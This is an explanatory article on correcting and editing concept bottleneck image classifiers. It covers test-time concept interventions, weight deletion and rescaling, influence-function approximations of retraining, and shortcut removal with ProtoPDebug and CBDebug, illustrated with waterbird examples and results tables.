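When a photograph hides a feature, people commonly set its concept to zero. Shin and colleagues tested this on bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. A black tern has black wings even when the photograph hides them, so entering "no" for black wings counts as evidence against the right species. It is safer to leave the model's prediction for a hidden feature's concept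 unchanged.

Giving every bird of a species the same labels can also cause a correct concept score to produce the wrong species. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Because the head learns only the majority version, it can recognise a white-bellied tern when the encoder wrongly predicts black underparts, then fail when someone corrects that score. The shared labels also make corrections look more effective than they are. Correcting every concept reduced the species error to zero only because the complete list of labels identifies the species.

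On SkinCon, whose labels vary between images, an error of about 29% remained after Shin and colleagues corrected every concept. With sequential and joint training, corrections increased the average error regardless of the rule used to choose the concepts. The researchers suspect that the concept list is too limited and that the models relied on leakage.

### Training a model to expect corrections

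In standard training, the model never encounters a correction. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, therefore simulate corrections during training. They start from a concept embedding model, which computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, $\mathbf c_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\mathbf c_i^{-}$ for "absent". The head receives a mixture of the two, set by the probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present:

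$$\hat{\mathbf c}_i=\hat p_i\,\mathbf c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,\mathbf c_i^{-}$$

A correction sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0, so that only one of the lists reaches the head.

Each training step first corrects a random selection of concepts, a quarter of them on average. An extra network then chooses up to six more to correct. This network learns to imitate a rule that uses the correct answer to pick the concept whose true value would most increase that answer's probability. The loss includes the prediction errors before and after the extra corrections, and a mistake made after $T$ of them counts $1.1^T$ times as much as one made before them, or about 1.8 times for six. When the model is in use, the extra network suggests which concepts to ask about.

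Without corrections, the best version of the new model classified 78.0% of birds correctly, compared with 79.0% for the earlier embedding model, which was trained with only random corrections and without the heavier penalty. With corrections, the new model did better. Random corrections to about a quarter of the concepts improved its accuracy by about 10%. After many corrections, it was more accurate with concepts chosen at random than the earlier model was with concepts chosen by a rule that had access to the correct answers.

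But correcting a unit in this model doesn't replace everything it passes on. Both lists come from the image, so they can carry other information about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more of this leakage here than in the earlier embedding model or in ordinary concept bottleneck models. Leakage can improve accuracy after a correction, because the extra information remains, but it also makes it harder to know what the corrected unit means.

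### A benchmark with a known rule

It is often hard to tell why a correction failed on real data, because nobody knows the exact rule that connects the concepts to the answer. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid this problem by generating data from a rule they set themselves. Their models classify pictures of fictional robots into two types using body parts such as feet and knees. The researchers allowed no corrections, up to one, up to three, or all, and chose which concepts to correct by how strongly each one affected the answer.

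They compared an ordinary end-to-end network with four designs: the original concept bottleneck model, the concept embedding model, a probabilistic version that represents each concept as a distribution (ProbCBM), and one that uses a single encoding of the image for both the concepts and its first answer (ECBM). The end-to-end network was right 88% of the time. These are the results for the original design when every correction was true:

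| Concepts in the model | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven in the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Twelve that people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The same twelve, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Twelve chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Twelve single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

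With the right concepts, correcting just one produced nearly all the gain. The concept that most often needed correcting was whether the robot had knees, which the encoder could only guess. In another test, the researchers forced the head's weight on knees to zero. Accuracy without corrections rose, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8.

The second row gives the results when concepts are missing from the list. The training images contained six of the ten foot shapes, and the list had a concept for each of those six. In the test set, 40% of the robots had one of the other four shapes. With every concept corrected, the model was right about 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest. The other three designs let extra information from the image reach the answer, but with this list none of them did better than the end-to-end network either.

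In the last three rows, true corrections lowered accuracy. To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's own predictions to 0 or 1 and entered them as if they were corrections. This added no information, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have relied on leakage in the exact scores. The embedding model lost almost no accuracy, partly because it needed corrections on only about 5% of robots.

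A second task tests whether corrections save work. A model decides whether a Sudoku board is valid using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and defers uncertain boards to a person, who can check some of the concepts. The work saved is the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts the person checks. On blurry boards, with a target accuracy of 99%, the original design saved 58.8% of the work without help and 66.6% with up to three checks per deferred board. Allowing all 27 checks raised the share of boards decided from 70.6% to 88.5%, but the work saved stayed at 66.6% because the extra checking offset the gain.

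### Experts who make mistakes

Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. With the seven concepts from the rule, the original design's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when the expert could correct at most one concept, but fell back to 86.0% when the expert could correct all of them. This is probably because the first correction usually went to a concept the encoder could barely detect, while later ones often replaced scores that were already right.

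The same risk is greater with an accurate encoder. Koh and colleagues' independent bird model got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or about 4 out of 112. If someone with 80% accuracy overwrote all 112, about 22 would be wrong. A correction is therefore worth making only where the person is more reliable than the unit.

Corrections with similar average accuracy can improve predictions by different amounts. Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model supply corrections from the pictures, and it was right about 80% of the time, as was the simulated expert. But the expert recovered 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have given, and the language model only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it did no better than chance. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the gains swapped as well.

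Making a model more responsive to corrections increases this risk. *Learning to Receive Help* reports that its training makes a model more receptive to every correction, including deliberately wrong ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) similarly found that models that gained more from correct values also lost more from incorrect ones.

### Related concepts left uncorrected

In the original design, overwriting one score leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a model gives a bird 0.7 for black wings and 0.3 for red wings, and someone raises red wings to 1. The head now receives evidence for both colours, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

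Koh and colleagues' group corrections prevent this for attributes that exclude one another. Shin and colleagues halved the error on birds by correcting 7 of the 28 groups when they chose groups by uncertainty, and 11 when they chose at random. For the same number of corrected concepts, correcting groups was less effective than correcting individually chosen concepts, probably because concepts in the same group give the head similar information. Correcting a group may still take less of the expert's time if one look at the wing is enough to correct all the wing-colour concepts.

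Grouping doesn't help with concepts that are more loosely connected. If the encoder misclassified a duck's feet as a perching bird's, it may have misclassified the bill too, but correcting the feet doesn't change the bill score. A model that predicts concepts one after another, as Havasi and colleagues' does, could use a correction to update later concepts, but not earlier ones.

### Faults that return on the next input

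A case correction applies to a single image, so someone has to repeat it whenever the encoder misses the beak again. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) reduces this repetition by adding a memory of past corrections. For each corrected image, the memory stores the corrected values and the encoder's internal description of the image, taken just before the concept layer. When a new image's description is close enough to a stored one, the program applies the same correction automatically. The researchers set the maximum distance for a match as high as they could without lowering accuracy on known examples.

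They tested the memory on birds and on handwritten digits, where the concept is the digit and the answer is whether it is odd or even. They also fine-tuned the model on the images that supplied the corrections.

| Accuracy on | No memory | Memory | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, with one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
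| Digits with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The bird test was easy for the memory because the new photographs were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the ones already corrected. The test therefore gives little evidence that a correction would carry over to another bird. Fine-tuning did better on two of the three tests, by a wide margin on the coloured digits. But the memory needs no further training, and a person can inspect it and delete a wrong correction that could otherwise affect many later answers.

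The memory corrects concept scores, so it can't fix a fault in the label head. Suppose the waterbird model receives a photograph of a landbird on a lake and gets every concept right: no webbed feet, no seabird beak, no tree-clinging body, and a water background. The total is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, so the model predicts waterbird. None of the concept scores is wrong, so the same mistake will recur until someone changes the weight on the background.

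## Changing a rule for all inputs without retraining

In the waterbird model, the faulty rule is the weight of 2.5 on water background. Because the head is linear, a person can find this rule by reading the weights and remove it by setting one number to zero. The total for the landbird on the lake then falls from 1.0 to −1.5, and the model correctly classifies the bird as a landbird. Some language models built with named concepts allow a similar edit that suppresses a concept throughout their output.

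Deleting the same weight repairs only one of the two birds from the earlier example:

| | Total before | Total after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A, a waterbird on land | −0.325 | −0.45 | landbird (wrong) |
| Bird B, a landbird on water | 0.175 | −2.2 | landbird (right) |

The problem with bird A is the constant, −1.5. Training fitted it when the background weight was still in place and most waterbirds got more than two points from the water behind them. Those points are now gone, but the head still requires 1.5 points of evidence to answer "waterbird". The deletion therefore also breaks some answers that used to be right. The same bird photographed on water used to score 1.925, and now it also scores −0.45.

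Any constant between −1.05 and 0.7 would classify both birds correctly. The list of weights doesn't show this range, so a person needs some data or a rule of thumb to choose a new value.

### Adding a readable head to a trained network

Few networks have a linear head on named concepts. The post-hoc concept bottleneck model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues adds one to a network that someone has already trained. Each concept gets a direction $c_i$, either from example images or from CLIP's text encoder. If $f(x)$ is the network's internal description of an image, a list of numbers called an embedding, the concept score is

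$$s_i(x)=\frac{\langle f(x),\,c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}$$

where the top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For a classifier of skin lesions, the researchers took eight concepts from a different skin dataset. For the text version, they looked up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and collected what the class has, is, is part of and is made of, along with its properties. The entry for "cat" supplies whiskers, four legs and sharp claws.

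They then fit the head to these scores while penalising large weights, mostly by their absolute size. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list to read for each class. In the skin model, the largest weights for malignant lesions were on blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, in line with medical knowledge. In a model of everyday photographs, the top five concepts for "hair drier" were shower, bathroom, toiletry, plumbing fixture and toilet. These mostly describe the room, which suggests that the model relies on a shortcut.

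The list can reveal a shortcut only if the concept set includes it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that a concept's weight may not reflect its causal effect, because concepts interact.

When the concepts are not enough for the task, a residual predictor $r$ can restore much of the lost accuracy. It is a second linear layer that reads the whole embedding and adds its output to the head's:

$$\text{class scores}=g(s(x))+r(f(x))$$

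The researchers train $r$ last, with the concept directions and the head $g$ frozen, so the concept weights stay the same.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB birds, accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000 skin lesions, AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
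| ISIC skin lesions, AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The eight skin concepts alone nearly match the original network on HAM10000 but score 0.085 lower on ISIC, although the paper describes them as matching it on both skin datasets.

### Deleting a shortcut whose name is known

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested global edits on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by object and surroundings. They set up ten tasks with five classes each. In each task, the training images of one class all contained some unrelated object, and the test images did not. In one task, every table in the training set appeared with a dog and every table in the test set with a cat. The edit changed the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.

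A second version of the edit also scaled up the remaining weights, so that their absolute values added up to the same total as before:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1+\frac{\text{sum of deleted weights}}{\text{sum of remaining weights}}\right)$$

with both sums taken over absolute values. Without this step, a class that loses a large positive weight is at a disadvantage against the other classes on every image, much as bird A was against the constant. In the waterbird model, the remaining weights add up to 3.5 and the deleted one was 2.5, so each remaining weight grows by a factor of 6/3.5, or about 1.71. Bird A's total becomes 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, and bird B's becomes −1.2 − 1.5 = −2.7, both correct. But the rule doesn't look at any data, and it would still fail on a waterbird with somewhat weaker evidence than bird A.

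| | No edit | Deletion | Deletion and rescaling | Fine-tuning on test-like images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| With residual | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Deletion alone did little, and in three of the ten tasks it made the concepts-only model worse. With rescaling, no task got worse, and the average gain was nearly half that of fine-tuning, without using any images from the new setting. The individual results are noisy because each test set had only about 50 images per class, so one photograph changes the accuracy on a class by about two points. The experiment also assumes that the person editing the model knows which concept is the shortcut.

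### Letting people choose what to delete

In a user study, 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning edited models for nine MetaShift tasks. For each task, they saw the five classes, which class to improve, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. They did not know what the shortcut was or how accurate the model was. They were told to remove concepts that might make the model less accurate in the real world, such as ones unrelated to the class.

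On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. The table shows accuracy on the affected class. "Best choice" is a search that picked the same number of concepts one at a time, using test accuracy.

| | No edit | Random choice | Users' choice | Best choice | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| With residual | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

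Each of the 30 users improved the models on average, and 8 of them improved every model they edited. Deleting random concepts lowered accuracy, so the gains came from choosing the right ones. The gains varied a lot by task. Users raised accuracy from 52% to 79% for keyboards that had always appeared with cats, but only from 42% to 46% for televisions that had always appeared with fireplaces, where fine-tuning reached 88%.

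An edit that favours one class could lower accuracy on the others, but the paper's results for all five classes suggest that this hardly happened. Averaged over the nine tasks, the concepts-only models' overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.2%. A ten-point gain on one class in five would produce about that increase if the other four stayed the same. Fine-tuning helped the affected class more but left overall accuracy at 79.9%, so it must have made other classes worse. The edit took half a minute of human judgment and gave higher overall accuracy than fine-tuning.

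These were easy conditions for people, though, because any volunteer can see that a cat has nothing to do with a keyboard. In a medical model, it may take an expert to tell a shortcut from a real symptom.

### What the residual leaves behind

A concept score is a weighted sum of the embedding, and the residual predictor takes the same embedding as input. If the embedding contains information about dogs, the residual can learn its own weight for that information, which stays in place when the named weight is set to zero. Suppose the waterbird model had a residual that added 3 points for water. After the edit, the landbird on the lake would have a total of −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, and the model would still classify it as a waterbird. The shortcut would also be harder to find, because it would no longer appear in the list of named weights.

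The MetaShift experiment with known shortcuts fits this explanation. Deletion with rescaling gained about 9 points without the residual and 6 with it. But in the user study, the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points. The models in that study used text concepts, which may have left less for the residual to learn, and the users removed several concepts rather than one.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual changed answers on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images only where the concepts had given a wrong one. This suggests that the residual doesn't harm accuracy on such images, but it doesn't rule out that the residual uses shortcuts, because a shortcut also corrects mistakes as long as the test images resemble the training images.

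Someone editing a model with a residual can check for this by switching the residual off and comparing accuracy on images where the shortcut fails. They could also leave it off permanently, but that would lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 points. Even a model without a residual may keep part of a deleted concept, since the directions for "dog" and "cat" probably overlap.

### Estimating what retraining would have given

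Rescaling is a rough substitute for refitting the head without the deleted concept. Full retraining would remove the concept properly, but it is slow. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the weights that retraining would have produced. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to newly added data. Both papers use influence functions, a statistical tool for predicting how a fitted model changes when its data change.

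Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights. They minimise the total training loss $R(\theta)$, so the slope of the loss there is zero: $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. An edit to the training data adds a term $\Delta(\theta)$, the loss on whatever comes in minus the loss on whatever goes out. The retrained weights $\theta^*$ then satisfy

$$\nabla R(\theta^*)+\nabla\Delta(\theta^*)=0$$

Near $\hat\theta$, each slope changes roughly in a straight line. Let $H$ and $H_\Delta$ be the Hessians of $R$ and $\Delta$ at $\hat\theta$, the tables of second derivatives that describe how fast the slopes change. Then

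$$\nabla\Delta(\hat\theta)+(H+H_\Delta)(\theta^*-\hat\theta)\approx 0$$

and solving for the new weights gives one step of Newton's method:

$$\theta^*\approx\hat\theta-(H+H_\Delta)^{-1}\,\nabla\Delta(\hat\theta)$$

The influence function also leaves out $H_\Delta$, because a small edit barely changes the curvature:

$$\theta^*\approx\hat\theta-H^{-1}\,\nabla\Delta(\hat\theta)$$

A simple model, an average, illustrates the error this omission causes. Nine values of 10 and one of 20 have an average of 11. Removing the 20 should give 10, and the influence function gives 10.1. With five values of 10 and five of 20, the average is 15. Removing all the 20s should give 10, but the influence function gives 12.5, which is half the correct change. A full Newton step would be exact in both cases.

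For the encoder, the edits differ only in $\Delta$:

| Edit | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Correct some concept labels | Loss with the new labels minus loss with the old ones |
| Remove training examples | Minus the concept loss on those examples |
| Remove concepts | Minus the loss on those concepts over all examples |

Removing a concept also changes the number of weights, which the formula can't handle. Both papers therefore keep the concept's unit with its last-layer weights fixed at zero, apply the update, and then remove the unit. This works because a linear head gives the same output whether a concept's score is zero or the concept is missing. For this edit, they compute the Hessian from the remaining concepts only, which makes the update a full Newton step.

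The encoder's scores have now shifted, so the head needs an update too. If $\hat g$ and $\bar g$ are the old and new encoders and $\hat f$ is the old head, the new head after a label correction is

$$\bar f=\hat f-H_{\hat f}^{-1}\sum_i\Big[\nabla_f L_Y\big(\hat f(\bar g(x_i)),y_i\big)-\nabla_f L_Y\big(\hat f(\hat g(x_i)),y_i\big)\Big]$$

When examples leave the training set, there is a further correction for the smaller set.

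A step like this can correct the answer for bird A. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of birds like A and B, the background weight is zero, and only the constant may change. The logistic function turns the totals of −0.45 and −2.2 into waterbird probabilities of 0.389 and 0.100. The slope of the usual logarithmic loss is the sum of each probability minus the correct answer, (0.389 − 1) + (0.100 − 0) = −0.511. Its curvature is 0.389 × 0.611 + 0.100 × 0.900 = 0.328. The Newton step therefore raises the constant by 0.511/0.328 = 1.56, from −1.5 to 0.06. This overshoots the best-fitting value of −0.175, but the totals become 1.11 for bird A and −0.64 for bird B, so both answers are correct.

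Unlike deletion with rescaling, this calculation needs labelled images. If those images came from the original Waterbirds training set, where the background nearly always matches the bird, the calculation could also raise the weight of any other unit that carries information about the background. Full retraining would have the same problem.

### How close the estimate comes

The encoder's full Hessian is far too large to invert, so Hu and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and breaks its matrix into two much smaller ones. They add a small number $\delta$ to the diagonal so that the inverse exists. The table uses the F1 score to compare the results with those of full retraining. This score combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

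| Data and edit | F1, retrained | F1, estimated | Minutes, retrained | Minutes, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, labels changed | 0.8825 | 0.8808 | 297.8 | 2.4 |
| Knee X-rays, one concept removed | 0.8448 | 0.8403 | 258.8 | 2.4 |
| Knee X-rays, 3% of examples removed | 0.8811 | 0.8797 | 319.4 | 2.5 |
| Birds, labels changed | 0.7971 | 0.7963 | 85.6 | 0.7 |
| Birds, ten concepts removed | 0.7811 | 0.7787 | 87.2 | 0.6 |
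| Birds, 3% of examples removed | 0.7838 | 0.7827 | 86.2 | 0.7 |

These times make the estimate more than 100 times faster than retraining, although the paper's text elsewhere says only "more than three times faster".

The small gaps in F1 are limited evidence that the method works. Most of the edits were small and all were random, so retraining may hardly have changed the score, and an unedited model might have come just as close. A more demanding test removed up to ten of the bird concepts that the method ranked as most influential. F1 fell by more than 0.025, and the estimate stayed within 0.005 of retraining, so it captured most of a measurable change.

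Lin and colleagues also gave 10% of the bird photographs wrong species labels, trained a model on the data, and then used the estimate to remove the effect of the mislabeled photographs. Accuracy rose from about 77.3% to 79.6%. When they removed the bad data in ten rounds, each starting from the previous estimate, the final accuracy was within 0.2 points of a retrained model's, so the errors did not build up much. The gap was larger for concepts but stayed constant.

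Removed data can leave a trace even when accuracy matches. The researchers removed 200 training photographs and then ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether an image was in its training data. The attack's average score for these photographs fell from 0.0635 before removal to 0.0521 afterwards, compared with 0.0495 for photographs the model had never trained on, so about a fifth of the original difference remained.

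None of these experiments removed a concept because it was a shortcut, or reported worst-group accuracy, so they show that the method can imitate retraining but not that it can repair a model like the waterbird classifier. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) instead retrains the model after removing concepts.

### Where the estimate should fail

The derivation assumes that the trained weights minimize a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and that the edit is small. Logistic regression, a linear model much like a label head, fits these assumptions well. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) found that, for such a model on handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing single training examples closely matched the effects of actually retraining without them.

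The encoder is a deep network, and its loss is not convex. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence functions often predict retraining poorly in neural networks. They are much better at predicting, roughly, how the network would change if it had to stay close to its current weights and outputs. That may be enough for repairing a model, where the aim is usually to keep everything else the same, but it may not satisfy someone who has to prove that a patient's data are gone. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, add that the predictions become less accurate as training continues, because small differences between two training runs grow.

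Estimates for large edits can be inaccurate even for convex models. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so it misses interactions between them. Shortcuts tend to involve large groups of similar images, such as every waterbird on water. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes that estimates are also less accurate when a model has about as many weights as training examples, or more. The bird model's label head alone has almost twice as many weights as the dataset has photographs.

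Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the encoder's error, but it offers little reassurance. It assumes a convex loss, and its main term is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'+\delta}+\frac{1}{\sigma+\delta}\right)C$$

where $C$ is the size of the slope that the edit introduces, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the smallest curvatures before and after it. Under the same assumptions, the original encoder is at most $C/(\sigma'+\delta)$ away from the retrained one, which is less. The proof therefore can't rule out that an edited encoder is further from the retrained one than the encoder was before the edit. The case for the method rests on the experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that very large edits may still require full retraining.

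They also point out that the label head is a single linear layer that takes little compute to train, so retraining it directly is "more practical and accurate" than estimating the result. The estimate saves time mainly on the encoder, where its assumptions are least likely to hold.

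## Retraining part of a network from feedback on its concepts

After someone deletes the weight on water background, the waterbird model still gets bird A wrong because its constant of −1.5 is too low for the remaining evidence. Refitting the constant on labelled images fixes this. If the images include two birds like B for every bird like A, the best-fitting constant is about −0.7. Bird A's total is then 1.05 − 0.7 = 0.35 and bird B's is −0.7 − 0.7 = −1.4, so the model classifies both correctly.

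This was easy because the model's other concepts describe only the bird and already had sensible weights. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deletion usually leaves more to repair. Other concepts may carry part of the deleted concept's signal, and a model that could rely on a shortcut may never have learned the useful concepts it needs once the shortcut is gone. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, an earlier version of the paper, calls the encoder in such a model "incomplete or entangled".

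Plain retraining can supply the missing concepts, but it can also bring the shortcut back. The influence-function edits of Hu and colleagues estimate the result of retraining, so they can bring the shortcut back too. Suppose the waterbird model had a fifth unit, for sandy shores, with a weight of zero because the water unit made it unnecessary. Once the water unit is gone, a sandy shore becomes one of the best clues in the training set, and retraining on that set will probably give the sandy-shore unit a positive weight. The person's feedback therefore has to change what training rewards as well as which units the model has.

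### From marked pixels to forbidden patches

An early way to do this was to penalise a network for using the wrong evidence. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, based their penalty on the input gradient, which measures how much an answer's probability changes when a pixel changes slightly. An expert draws a mask $m$ for each training image, with 1 for pixels that are relevant to the answer and 0 for the rest. The loss then gains the term

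$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert (1-m_i)\odot \mathrm{IG}(x_i,y_i)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the input gradient and $\odot$ multiplies it by the mask pixel by pixel. The network pays a penalty whenever an irrelevant pixel affects its answer. Ross and colleagues report that their models generalised much better when test conditions differed from training conditions. Research in which people correct a model's explanations like this became known as explanatory interactive learning.

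Masks are slow to draw, and each one applies to a single image, since the water will be in a different place in the next photograph. A mask also can't separate two properties of the same object, so masking a cube can't train a network to use its shape and ignore its colour. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) therefore moved the feedback from pixels to objects and their properties. In its tests on CLEVR-Hans, a dataset with built-in shortcuts, explanations based on objects and properties revealed shortcuts that visual explanations alone could not identify, and feedback on these explanations made it possible to revise the model. But the method needs a fixed list of concepts in advance.

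*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) uses no such list. In a part-prototype network, each unit stores a prototype, a point in the network's internal space that corresponds to a patch of some training image. The unit's score for a new image is the similarity between the prototype and the closest patch in that image, and a linear layer turns the units' scores into an answer. A person works out what a unit means by looking at the patches that best match its prototype.

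Deleting prototypes runs into both of the problems above. If someone deletes a prototype that matches the background and fine-tunes the rest, another prototype can start matching the same background. If they freeze the remaining prototypes and refit only the last layer, accuracy is usually poor, because training puts little pressure on a network with a strong shortcut to learn good prototypes for anything else.

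Their method, ProtoPDebug, keeps a record of what the network must not learn again. A person looks at each prototype on the training images that activate it most. If it seems to match something irrelevant, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation and adds the patch to a forbidden set $\mathcal F_y$, either for one class $y$ or for all of them. Fine-tuning then adds a forgetting loss, averaged over the $v$ classes:

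$$\ell_{\text{for}}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P^y,\;f\in\mathcal F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,f)$$

Here $\mathcal P^y$ is the set of prototypes for class $y$, and $\mathrm{act}(p,f)$ increases as prototype $p$ gets closer to forbidden patch $f$. Because the loss takes the maximum over the class's prototypes, it also penalises any other prototype that takes the original one's place near a forbidden patch. A second term, the remembering loss, rewards prototypes for staying close to patches the person approved.

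The researchers tested this on five bird species, adding coloured squares to the training images of three of them but not to the test images. With one marked example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on clean images. An earlier method based on pixel masks did worse, even with a mask for every training image. ProtoPDebug still sometimes learned the water in the background, which the feedback had not forbidden.

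The researchers then tested real backgrounds, using five bird species for which ordinary prototype networks relied heavily on the background. In each round, ten people recruited online judged whether patches showed part of the bird or only the background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. After the first corrections, the network mostly stopped using branches and sky but began to use the sea for one species. After the second, the reviewers accepted every prototype. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69, with most of the gain coming from two of the five species. On chest X-rays for COVID-19, it rose from 0.26 to 0.54, though the feedback came from the researchers' own laboratory.

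### Turning marked concepts into weights on images

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the unwanted concepts no longer predict the answer. A user marks these concepts, and the program deletes them from the model. It then uses their scores as labels for the training images. For $N$ images and $k$ marked concepts, these labels form an $N \times k$ table, $\hat V$. If "beach" is marked, the table contains an estimate of how beach-like each photograph is, although nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

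The next step, permutation weighting, gives each image a weight. The program pairs every image's row of scores $v$ with its correct answer $y$, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the answers. In the shuffled set, beaches no longer go with waterbirds. A classifier $\eta$ learns to estimate the probability that a pair came from the shuffled set, and each image gets the weight

$$u_i=\frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}$$

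To see why this works, let $p(y,v)$ be how often an answer and a set of scores occur together in the real data. In the shuffled data, the same combination occurs with frequency $p(y)\,p(v)$. With equally large sets, a perfect classifier would output

$$\eta=\frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y)\,p(v)+p(y,v)}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad u=\frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y,v)}$$

Multiplying the real frequencies by these weights gives $p(y)\,p(v)$, so the scores and the answer become independent. Combinations that are rare in the real data, such as a waterbird on land, get large weights. In practice, the program averages over five shuffles and uses cross-validation so that the classifier never evaluates a pair it was trained on.

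For one randomly chosen user, Enouen and Galhotra report the average weight in each group of the Waterbirds training set. The second row below shows the weights the formula would give if the marked scores had identified every background correctly.

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
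| Weight for full independence | 0.8 | 5.2 | 14.7 | 0.3 |
| Average weight assigned | 1.1 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

The assigned weights reduce the correlation between bird type and background but don't remove it. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbird images and receive about 39% of their total weight. For bird type and background to be independent, they would need 74%, the share of land backgrounds in the whole training set. After reweighting, water backgrounds still account for about 61% of the waterbirds' weight and only 12% of the landbirds', so the background can still help a model predict the bird type.

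The weights are only as reliable as the names of the marked units. The method also needs training examples that are exceptions to the unwanted correlation. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments, every table in the training set appeared with a dog, so the method would have had no tables without dogs to give extra weight to.

Augmentation, the last step before retraining, creates some artificial exceptions to the shortcut. The program alters images with low weights most often, because these fit the shortcut. To get the probability of altering an image, it subtracts the image's weight from the largest weight, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and usually squares it. If every image had its group's average weight from the table, the program would alter every waterbird on water, 85% of the landbirds on land, 42% of the landbirds on water, and no waterbirds on land.

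The program adds a marked concept to the picture and leaves the correct answer unchanged. In a model with text concepts, it blends three parts photograph with one part generated image of the concept. A photograph of a waterbird on a lake might get a faint layer of bamboo, which makes bamboo a less reliable sign of a landbird. In a prototype network, the program pastes in patches that strongly activate a marked prototype.

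How much of the network then changes depends on the model. For the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, whose concept scores come from CLIP, the researchers froze the encoder and refitted only the linear layer. For PIP-Net, a part-prototype network, they fine-tuned the entire network on the training set for 30 more passes, half as many as in its main training. Only the first method is partial retraining. After PIP-Net is fine-tuned on the modified data, somebody needs to inspect its prototypes again.

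### What six users' feedback achieved

Six computer science graduate students gave the feedback. Each marked concepts in four models, a PIP-Net and a post-hoc model for each of two datasets. The datasets were Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors. The researchers had trained each model from three random starting points, so two students worked on each trained copy. For PIP-Net, the students saw the ten patches that most activated each prototype. For the post-hoc model, they saw a list of words, to which the researchers had added some possible shortcuts.

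The table shows the average worst-group accuracy over the six sessions. ProtoPDebug can't be used on the post-hoc model because its encoder stays fixed.

| | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Deletion | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
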